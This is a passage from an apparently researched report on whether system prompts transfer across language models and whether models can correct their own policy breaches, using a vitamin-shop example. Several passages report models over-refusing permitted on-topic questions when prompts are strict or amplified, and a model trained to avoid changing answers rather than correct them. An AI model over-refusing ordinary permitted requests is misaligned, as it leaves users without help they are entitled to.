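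Training on varied templates helped the small models most, mainly on their worst templates. Training Llama 3.2 1B for longer on one template raised its worst score only from 0.210 to 0.242, so more training alone doesn't explain the improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, varied templates slightly lowered the worst score. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40 to 57% of performance.

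How training combines the templates also matters. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce errors on one batch of examples, and different templates for the same example called for conflicting changes to 57 to 64% of the weights. When a batch contained all the templates for an example, these changes partly cancelled out. Using one template per batch avoided this and gave the most reliable gains in worst scores. Sadrieh and Štefánik also tried two more elaborate methods that explicitly train a model to treat paraphrases alike, but these mostly did no better, because what the models learned didn't carry over to new tasks.

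### Larger models are often steadier

When the models were trained on one template, the gap between Llama's scores on its best and worst templates was 0.419 at 1B and 0.211 at 8B. Qwen's gap rose slightly with model size, from 0.310 to 0.337, though it fell from 60% to 53% of the average score. The evidence that small models are more sensitive to the choice of template therefore comes mainly from Llama.

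Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that larger Qwen3 models were less sensitive to how an instruction was worded. Choi gave instruction-tuned models ten paraphrases of an instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and scored the resulting rankings from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of the scores across paraphrases was 0.091 for the 1.7B model, 0.033 for the 4B model and 0.013 for the 8B model. The smallest model scored anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase.

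A possible explanation comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They measured how much a combination of words affects a model's answer beyond the separate effects of the words. For the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner, the effect of the pair is

I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

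where v is the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees only the listed words. They then changed small details of the template, such as capital letters and separators, and checked how far these effects moved.

Across 50 open models, the effects were generally more stable in larger models of the same series. They were also more stable in instruction-tuned models than in base models, and in prompts with at least one example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, were less stable than models that use them all, perhaps because a small change in wording can send the text through different weights. The improvement was mostly in effects that involve only a few words, while effects that depend on many words stayed unstable. Qin and colleagues didn't test behaviour policies, but a policy that depends on several parts of a message at once, like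 the shop's policy on mixed questions, might remain sensitive to wording even in a large model.

Across model families, size is a poor guide to how stable a model's performance is when the prompt changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found no reliable link between size and stability among ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. On a sentiment classification test, rewording the prompt changed the accuracy of the 3.8B Phi-4-mini by 8 points and that of Mistral-7B by 50. Even within a family, a larger model is not always more stable. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which used questions about images, a larger Qwen model varied less across prompt formats than a smaller one (2.6 points against 7.1), while a larger Gemma varied more (5.9 against 3.9).

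Stronger models' results still vary with the wording of a prompt. *FrontierOR* (2026) replaced the descriptions of 20 optimisation tasks with versions written by another AI system, and Claude Opus 4.6's scores rose or fell by 1 to 5 points. Those changes are small compared with the ones in small models, but a five-point drop from 95% adherence would double the shop's breaches.

### What later training changes

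Choi also fine-tuned the three Qwen3 models on the passage task, using one fixed instruction each time, and then tested them on ten unseen paraphrases. The standard deviation across the paraphrases fell by 67 to 71% for the 1.7B model and 54 to 57% for the 4B model. Fine-tuning on a task can therefore make a small model less sensitive to wording, even when the instruction does not vary during training.

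For the 8B model, which was already steady, the result depended on the training instruction. A short instruction lowered the standard deviation from 0.0126 to 0.0086, while one with a detailed definition of relevance raised it to 0.0189. Neither change was statistically reliable alone, but the difference between them was. Gemma-2-9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none.

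The wording of training prompts can also affect performance on tasks outside the training data. In *Training Prompt Matters*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same task with 21 versions of the instruction. Scores on that task were nearly identical, but scores on other tasks varied widely. When Llama-2-7b-chat was trained to summarise Amazon reviews, one paraphrase left its score on an earlier task 65% lower than the original instruction did, while another left it 91% higher. Two models with the same base and training data could therefore respond differently to the shop's prompt because of wording in the training prompts that the shop never sees.

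### Family or recipe?

It is hard to tell from a model's family name how its developers trained it after pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, compared four models built on Llama-3.1-8B. One was Meta's instruction-tuned version, two came from the Tülu 3 project, and one was trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model read a forum post and another model's reply, then wrote its own reply. The team counted how often the final paragraph contained a hedge such as "perhaps".

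When the earlier reply came from Meta's model, the four models hedged in 40%, 28%, 29% and 20% of their replies, in the order above. The R1-trained model's hedging rate also changed a lot with its partner. It hedged in 34% of replies to a copy of itself and 16% of replies to a Tülu model. This 18-point gap was about 1.4 times the largest that Zhang and colleagues found in a matched comparison of different families.

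This is good evidence that the recipe can matter at least as much as the family, but not that it always matters more. The two Tülu models behaved almost identically, and the largest effect depended on the R1-trained model. When models replied directly to the post, hedging in the final paragraph varied by up to 19.5 points between recipes and up to 23.4 between families. The count of hedging words also agreed only modestly with a model judge on these Llama replies (kappa 0.38), and hedging isn't the same as following a policy. Still, developers should test a prompt on the exact version they plan to use, because another model built on the same base may respond differently.

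### Format, order and wording

In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that changing the order of the examples in a prompt could produce large differences in accuracy, as *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) recounts. One ordering gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. When Lu's team ranked the prompts on models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that changing only a prompt's format could also produce large differences in accuracy.

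Moving an example within a prompt can change how much it counts as evidence, because a model processes each example in the context of the text before it. The odds formula can't explain this effect, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order.

These results are old, but Choi's scores show a similar pattern for wording in newer models. The paraphrase that worked best on the 1.7B Qwen3 was the second worst on the 4B version. The rank correlation between the paraphrase scores of these two models is about 0.07, compared with about 0.49 between the 1.7B and 8B models. Ten paraphrases are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the choice of paraphrase hardly mattered on the 8B model, where all ten scored between 0.69 and 0.73.

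Some changes to a prompt help one model family and hurt another. In *Brittlebench* (2026), padding the prompt hurt Mistral and Gemma especially badly. Another group of changes, called prompt augmentation, moderately lowered Mistral's performance, made little difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly helped Gemma. Paraphrasing a prompt can also change how models rank against each other, as it did in a study of 20 models and 39 tasks by Mizrahi and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

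Part of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked models to reason before answering, accuracy on a science test seemed to fall by 72 to 88%. The scoring program checked only the first character of each reply, and searching the whole reply for the final answer recovered about 94% of the loss. Choi found that training seemed to make the 8B Qwen3 more sensitive when it wrote out its answers, but the increase disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Similarly, a shop that checks for refusals by searching for "I can't" would miss them if a new model declined in other words.

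### Narrower targets

Some prompts are harder to follow because they ask for something more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SteerEval test, which has targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a narrower one to express it through self-directed choice, and the narrowest to use the word "self-authored". GPT-4.1-mini rated how well each reply met its target, from 0 to 4.

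Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it writes, lost control sharply as the targets became narrower. One such method on Gemma-2-9B had an average rating of about 3.0 for broad targets and 0.1 for the narrowest. Prompting was much more consistent, with averages of 2.7, 3.0 and 2.8 from the broadest level to the narrowest.

Models did differ on some narrow targets. For specific features of language, such as including "(i.e.,", a prompt without examples scored 1.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.85 on Gemma-2-9B and 3.00 on Qwen-2.5-7B. With three examples, all three models scored between 2.86 and 2.90. Examples can therefore make up for a model's weaker response to an instruction. However, adding more, up to 16, tended to help less with the narrowest targets and sometimes hurt. Xu and colleagues tested one target at a time in single replies, which is easier than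 following the shop's whole policy.

### Turning up the system prompt

If a model responds too weakly to a system prompt, a developer can try to amplify the prompt's effect. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this by running the model twice for each token, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The adjusted probabilities are

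p = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

where z_sys and z_def are the logits with the developer's prompt and the default prompt. Setting α to 0 gives the model's normal behaviour, and larger values push it further from the default.

Suppose a customer asks whether magnesium will stop their migraines, and the reply can begin only with "Sorry" or "Magnesium". With the default prompt, "Sorry" scores 2 points lower than "Magnesium", which gives it a probability of 12%. The shop's prompt adds 2 points to "Sorry", which makes the scores equal and raises its probability to 50%. Setting α to 1 adds another 2 points and raises the probability to 88%.

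The method amplifies unwanted effects in the same way. If the shop's prompt also raises the chance of refusing to state a dose from 2% to 12%, a shift of about 2 in log-odds, setting α to 1 raises that chance to about 50%.

Dong and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models. In one test, they checked whether replies met constraints such as length limits. In another, they told the model to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine. The table shows percentages before and after amplification.

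| Model | Constraints met, α = 0 | Constraints met, α = 1 | Off-topic refused, α = 0 | Off-topic refused, α = 1 | On-topic accepted, α = 0 | On-topic accepted, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 76.2 | 53.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 | 68.0 | 33.1 | 46.5 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 | 70.4 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 | 80.3 | 17.9 | 60.6 | 98.9 | 72.5 |
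| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 50.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 | 66.0 |

With amplification, Llama gained 8.5 points on constraints and the other four models gained 1 to 2.5. The average gain is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives 5.2. Amplification also has the same drawback as a stricter prompt, because on-topic acceptance fell for all five models, although the text describes it as stable or rising.

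A more targeted version replaces the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, such as an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. With α at 3, Llama accepted 96% of on-topic questions and refused 63% of ordinary off-topic ones, but only 5% of those designed to trick it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same setting raised acceptance from 53% to 78% but lowered refusals from 66% to 53%. A developer would therefore have to tune both α and the prompt for each model.

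Amplification also made wording matter less. Across five wordings of the constraints on Qwen-2.5-7B, scores ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% with α at 1. The best and worst wordings switched ranks. The method roughly doubles the computation per reply and requires access to the logits, which Dong and colleagues got by using open models.

### Measuring whether a prompt transfers

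To measure transfer, a developer should run every candidate prompt on every candidate model, with the same messages, sampling settings and judge. Let A(p, m) be the adherence of model m with prompt p. If the developer tuned p on one model and wants to use it on another model, t, the gain from transfer is A(p, t) − A(p₀, t), where p₀ is a plain baseline prompt. The developer should also calculate the shortfall, which is the best adherence that any candidate prompt achieves on t minus A(p, t), because a transferred prompt can beat the baseline and still be far from the best available. The developer should choose prompts on one set of messages and measure them on another, because the prompt that scores best on the first set may have done so partly by chance.

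Here is an invented example with two prompts and four models:

| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 90% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 66% | 90% | 66% |

The better prompt depends on which models the shop will use, and the mean breach rate doesn't show this. If the shop uses only model 1, prompt B is better because it cuts breaches from 9% to 1%. If the shop might switch to model 4, prompt A is safer, because about a third of that model's replies would break the policy with prompt B.

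Real results are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for solving chess puzzles and tried them on other recent models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. But a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving an optimised system prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

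Prompts may transfer badly when developers cut them to the minimum that works on one model. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened few-shot prompts separately for six models and then tried each prompt on all six. Most transferred, but at temperature 0 the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five other models. Prompts that kept more information tended to transfer better, so a few words that look redundant on the current model may be worth keeping.

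Even a small difference in compliance between models can matter over a conversation. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), compliance after pressure ranged from 93.8% for GLM to 97.1% for Gemma, a much narrower range than across the nine models in Liu's tests of company policies. If replies were independent, GLM would have a 28% chance of giving twenty compliant replies in a row, and Gemma would have a 56% chance.

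## Can a model correct its own breaches of a policy?

Even with a well-chosen prompt, a model will sometimes breach the policy, and rewording the prompt for every model is slow. A developer can instead try self-correction. In intrinsic self-correction, the model must find its own breaches as well as fix them.

### Draft, critique, revise

The best-known version of this loop comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, with a different prompt for each step. If M is the model, x is the customer's message and || joins pieces of text together, the first round is:

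1. Draft: y₀ = M(p_draft || x)
2. Critique: f₀ = M(p_critique || x || y₀)
3. Revision: y₁ = M(p_revise || x || y₀ || f₀)

The model then criticises y₁ and revises it, repeating these steps until a critique contains a stop signal or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in Madaan's tests. Each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

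Suppose a customer asks the vitamin shop how much magnesium is in each tablet and whether it is safe with blood-pressure pills. The model's draft gives the dose and adds that magnesium is usually fine with such pills. The shop then gives the model its policy and asks it to find any faults in the draft. A good critique would quote the sentence about the pills, identify it as medical advice and propose telling the customer to ask a pharmacist instead. The revision makes that change and keeps the dose. A second critique finds no faults, and the shop sends the reply after four calls to the model rather than one.

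Madaan and colleagues asked for critiques that pointed to particular phrases and proposed particular changes. Such specific critiques helped a lot on some tasks. When ChatGPT had to rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

The loop worked much better for conversation than for mathematics. GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts in a dialogue task, while its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The model rarely found anything to fix in its maths answers, and ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94% of problems. The dialogue result has limited relevance to the shop because it measures which reply people or GPT-4 preferred, not which one followed a policy.

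The loop also needs a fairly capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, often couldn't write a critique in the required format. Even when Madaan's team supplied a good critique, the model tended to repeat its draft or invent more conversation.

### Knowing, noticing and repairing

To correct a breach, a model has to know the rule, notice that the draft breaks it, and fix the draft without damaging the parts that were right. The developer can largely meet the first requirement by pasting the policy into the critique prompt. But knowing a rule is clearly not enough, since Gemini Flash-Lite could state its constraints while breaking them.

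Self-correction seems to fail mostly at the critique step. Madaan's team read 35 cases in which the loop failed to improve a program or a maths answer. In 33% of them the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. In only 6% was the suggestion good but applied incorrectly by the model.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a similar gap when they gave Llama-3.3-70B an answer that had started off topic. The model stopped and restarted in only 7 to 13.5% of cases, but about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. They also pushed the model off topic by altering its internal state as it wrote. In that test, an instruction to watch for going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. So a prompt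 can make a model attempt more corrections without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

A model can also detect a fault without correcting it. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced small models to begin their reasoning with a stereotype, such as the idea that chief executives need to be dominant and therefore male. The models wrote something like "Wait" or "But" in 11.8 to 32.6% of cases, yet usually went on to justify the stereotype. *AhaPro* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to find a better answer from finding one but failing to adopt it.

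A repair can also remove too much. If the model replaces the whole magnesium reply with a refusal, it removes the dose, which the policy required, along with the medical advice. One precaution is to forbid changes to anything the critique didn't flag. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) does this after an external checker has listed the violations.

### The arithmetic of a second look

Whether the loop helps depends on how often it repairs breaches compared with how often it spoils good replies. Let a be current adherence, b the chance that a round of revision spoils a compliant reply, and c the chance that it repairs a breach. Adherence after the next round is

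a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

Suppose the shop's assistant starts at 80% adherence, with b = 0.10 and c = 0.30. Out of 100 drafts, revision spoils 8 of the 80 good ones and repairs 6 of the 20 bad ones, so adherence falls to 78%. A second round lowers it to 76.8%, and it keeps falling towards c/(b + c), or 75%, where each round spoils as many replies as it repairs. Adherence falls even though revision is three times as likely to repair a bad reply as to spoil a good one, because the assistant starts with four times as many good replies as bad ones.

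With the same loop, an assistant that starts at 50% adherence would improve to 60% after one round and would also end up at 75%. Revision helps only if c/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the current adherence, c is the share of breaches fixed per round and b is the share of good replies spoiled. Self-correction therefore has a harder time adding anything when the prompt already works well. At 80% adherence, c has to be more than 4 times b, and at 95% more than 19 times. If c stays at 0.30, the loop could spoil no more than about 0.15% of good replies per round and still hold the 99.5% that the shop needs for twenty-reply conversations.

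The two rates also show which ability to work on. Suppose the critique flags half of all breaches and the revision fixes 60% of those, which gives c = 0.30. Suppose it also raises a false alarm on 20% of good replies and the revision spoils half of those, which gives b = 0.10. If the critique caught every breach but raised as many false alarms, the long-run level would rise from 75% to about 86%. If it caught no more breaches but cut false alarms to 2%, the level would rise to about 97%. (With a perfect checker there would be no false alarms, and adherence would tend to 100%.)

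Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and tested it in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used a single round of correction to measure 1 − b and c, which *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls the confidence level and the critique score. From these they predicted accuracy over five rounds for eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, on eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy.

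The formula assumes that a reply either complies or doesn't, that b and c stay the same in every round, and that a revision depends only on the latest draft. The last assumption held in Yang's tests, where the model saw only its latest answer, but Self-Refine keeps the whole history in the prompt. On real traffic, c may fall in later rounds, because the early rounds fix the easy breaches and leave the hard ones. The formula also assumes that every reply goes through every round, but a loop that stops when the critique finds nothing wrong can protect good replies from later false alarms.

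### Why it failed on reasoning

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. They found that every model they tested changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

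| Model | Maths, first answer | Maths, after two rounds | Common sense, first answer | Common sense, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Some earlier papers reported large gains on the same tests, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which guarantees that b is zero. GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with this help, but the gain disappeared without it.

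Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. Asking a model to look for problems also implies that there are some. On multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options are often fairly plausible, that implication can be enough to make a model change its answer.

Huang et al. also found that some apparent benefits of self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one of Madaan's tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the critique step made clear that it had to use all of them. In Huang's rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt raised it to 81.8% with a single call, and revision then lowered it to 75.1%. A shop should therefore put its whole policy in the system prompt before testing whether revision helps, or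 it may pay for several extra calls to make up for an instruction it left out.

### Checking a rule and checking a proof

Huang's team allowed that self-correction might work on behaviour. They suggested that models can properly judge whether a reply is inappropriate, even though they struggle to find errors in their own reasoning.

There are two good reasons to expect this. A model can check the magnesium reply just by looking for a sentence about the customer's medication, without knowing whether magnesium is safe with blood-pressure pills. To check a proof, it has to redo much of the reasoning, and whatever misled it the first time will probably mislead it again. The model can also tell from the rule how to repair the reply, whereas it may find an error in a proof and still have no idea how to prove the result.

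Newer models correct themselves much better when answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on logic puzzles in which the model must choose true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a solution is easy to check. They also used multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning test. The next table converts their results into the two rates in the formula: the share of wrong answers that revision corrected (c) and the share of right answers that it made wrong (b).

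| Model | Logic puzzles, repaired | Logic puzzles, spoiled | BBEH multiple choice, repaired | BBEH multiple choice, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

One round of self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the puzzles from 76% to 94%, but its score on the multiple-choice questions slipped from 35% to 34.5%. Stav's team had two other models rate how easy each BBEH task was to check, and tasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from self-correction (a correlation of 0.65). Huang's pessimism about self-correction therefore no longer holds in general, though it still fits some tasks well.

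Gemini 3 Pro gained only about one point on the BBEH questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less left to fix, or that it already corrects itself while reasoning towards its first answer. They didn't test the strongest models of late 2026 or long, open-ended writing.

The shop's policy probably falls between the puzzles and the reasoning questions. It is easy to check whether a reply states the dose, but harder to decide whether "many customers take magnesium for sleep" counts as medical advice. In the earlier tests of company policies, a model judge with a checklist missed many errors but rarely flagged a good reply. By the arithmetic above, that is better than catching more errors but often flagging good replies. But the shop would need a suitable checklist for every new message, and the judge agreed with people much less often when it had only the full policy.

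How often the model changes its drafts is worth tracking. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. If 95% of the shop's drafts comply and the model rewrites half of them, the critique prompt is probably leading it to find fault.

### "Moral self-correction"

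Most research on whether models can correct their behaviour, as opposed to their reasoning, concerns stereotypes and toxic language. It began with *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all with some preference training. The paper used "self-correction" loosely, because the model had no draft to revise. The model received an instruction to avoid bias before it answered, and in one condition it first wrote out how it might follow the instruction.

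The first experiment used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say who wasn't comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For the largest model, the instruction and the written reasoning together cut the bias score by 84%.

In the second experiment, the model filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about people's jobs, such as one about a nurse ending a shift. Without an instruction, its use of female pronouns correlated at about 0.5 with the share of women in each job. The correlation fell to about 0 with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and rose to nearly 1 with an instruction to match the employment statistics.

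In the third experiment, models decided whether to admit a student to a law course, and only the student's race varied. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. A stern rule about medical advice can overcorrect in the same way.

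Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability to reduce bias when instructed appeared at 22 billion parameters and usually improved with size and preference training. They argued that models of this size can follow instructions and have learned what people mean by bias, since the prompts never defined it. This is good evidence that large models have learned the rule, but much weaker evidence about whether they can notice and repair a breach in text they have already written.

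*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) later disputed the threshold. It tested models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters and found improvements from 3.8 billion upwards, while a 1-billion-parameter model got worse. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Phi-3, beat every Llama-2 model on BBQ, even the 70-billion-parameter one, and the paper attributed this to Phi-3's safety training. The models came from different families, so 3.8 billion isn't a firm threshold either, but size clearly isn't the only factor.

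More specific instructions helped, especially with the smaller models. On the pronoun test, models of 3.8 billion parameters and above scored perfectly when the instruction gave away the answer by telling them to use "they". But when Liu and Xue's team asked for biased answers, the 7B and 70B Llama-2 models became more biased on every test. The models seem to have been following instructions more than making moral judgements. That might be enough for a shop, as long as the model follows only the shop's instructions.

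Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked whether models recognise the improvements they make. Mistral-7B's accuracy on BBQ questions about age rose from 59% to 87% when it was told to avoid bias, and to 99% when it also wrote out its reasoning. It also wrote less toxic text over several rounds. Yet when the team showed it two of its own replies from the same conversation and asked which was less toxic, it was right less often than its success at reducing toxicity would suggest. Results were similar for Gemma-7B and a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

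The comparison is a little unfair, because two replies from one conversation may be almost equally toxic. Still, the result suggests that a model can improve a reply without detecting what was wrong with it. This may not matter to a developer who runs one round of revision. It matters more in a loop where the model's own assessments determine when to stop, and such a model would be a poor judge of which draft is best.

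*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance stabilised over repeated rounds of self-correction. The experiments mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and repeated the instruction to self-correct in every round. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance reached its final level after the first round. Removing toxic language from free text took about six rounds on average.

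Liu and Mao's team propose that the instruction activates a moral "concept" inside the model, which makes its answers vary less until they stop changing. To test this, they measured how closely the model's internal state matched a direction associated with non-toxic text, and found that the match levelled off over successive rounds. But when they inserted an instruction to be toxic at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal state became more toxic at once, even after several rounds of moral instructions. The improvement therefore seems to depend on repeating the moral instruction. Compliance can also level off before it is complete, as in the arithmetic example, where it converges to 75%.

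Feng's 2026 results are much less encouraging. Her team tested four small models on six measures of fairness and on science and maths questions. Asking the models to correct their answers lowered every model's average score. The average for Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length before answering, fell from 77.5 to 64.0, and its score on one of the fairness tests fell from 72.4 to 20.6.

The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. The two Liu studies of BBQ performance used only questions whose right answer is "unknown". Any instruction that makes a model more cautious will raise its score on such a test, and too much caution can't make an answer wrong. When Feng and colleagues planted a stereotype in a piece of reasoning and then tried to correct the reasoning, the models often refused to answer or produced incoherent rewrites. A test with a wider range of right answers would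 count both as failures.

### Teaching a model to correct itself

If a model corrects itself badly when asked, a developer could use examples to show it how. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tried this with four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 text-classification datasets. They put eight examples in the prompt, each with a text, the model's own prediction and the correct label. They then gave the model a new text with its first prediction and asked for a corrected one.

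This method never did better than ordinary examples. The two performed equally well when all the predictions in the examples were right. Once a quarter of the examples contained a corrected error, this method was significantly worse, and it got worse as that share increased. Early trials with a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

A likely reason is that eight examples of wrong first predictions suggest that first predictions are usually wrong, so the model changes good ones too. The examples also gave no reasons for the corrections, unlike the critiques in Self-Refine. If the shop wants to show corrected drafts in its prompt, it should probably include the critique, along with several good drafts left unchanged. Nobody in this study tested that combination on a behaviour policy.

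Training on corrections has related problems. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got 52.6% of difficult maths problems right at the first attempt and 41.4% after reviewing its work. After they fine-tuned it on its own successful corrections, its accuracy still fell on the second attempt. Training on pairs of wrong and right answers made the second attempt 1.8 points more accurate than the first. When they added pairs in which a right answer stayed the same, to discourage the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, it scored 55.0% on both attempts and neither corrected a wrong answer nor changed a right one to a wrong one.

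Kumar's team identified two causes. First, the training examples contained the old model's mistakes, but the newly trained model made different ones. Second, a model can do well in training by giving its best first answer and leaving it unchanged, without learning to correct anything.

Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The first stage rewards a better second attempt while holding the first attempt close to the original model's. This prevents the model from simply moving all its effort into the first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress, so the reward for the second attempt is

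r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, repairing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, leaving a wrong one earns 0 and spoiling a right one earns −2.

After this training, the model got 60.0% right at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose from about 10% to 15%, and the share of right answers it made wrong fell from 30% to about 2%. As in the shop example, the larger improvement was in keeping right answers unchanged. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, so further rounds may not keep helping. Training also relied on known correct answers. For a behaviour policy, something would have to judge whether each attempt complied, and the model would learn that judge's mistakes too.

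More recent work also suggests that imitation alone isn't enough. When McKenzie's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, the model restarted its answers more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning before they reply.

Feng's team trained versions of a model on both unbiased first answers and corrections of biased ones. Asking these versions to correct themselves then raised their average scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Their first answers had already averaged between 80.6 and 81.7, which left little for self-correction to improve.

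## Does accurate feedback make repeated revision reliable?

A model that can't find its own policy violations may still be able to fix them once something else points them out. If the revised reply still violates the policy, either the feedback was wrong or the model used correct feedback badly. The difference matters because a better checker won't help much if the model uses accurate feedback badly.

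### Good and bad feedback for the same replies

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models revise 1,080 of their own replies and varied only the feedback. The replies had to meet constraints that a program could check, such as length, format and keywords. Before revision, the replies met 84% of the constraints.

| Feedback | Constraints met after one revision |
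|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the reply | 70% |
| None, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

Feedback from the judge that saw only the reply made revision worse because it led the model to break constraints that the first reply had met. Revision broke about 24% of these constraints with this feedback, compared with 4% without feedback. It repaired about 34% of the unmet constraints, close to the 37% it repaired without feedback.

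A shop could easily make a similar mistake by asking a second model whether a reply is good without giving it the policy. Kumar and Pothuneedi's team tested something close to this on 300 of the replies. They gave a judge the user's request but none of the constraints, and revising the replies based on its feedback lowered the share of constraints met by 8 percentage points.

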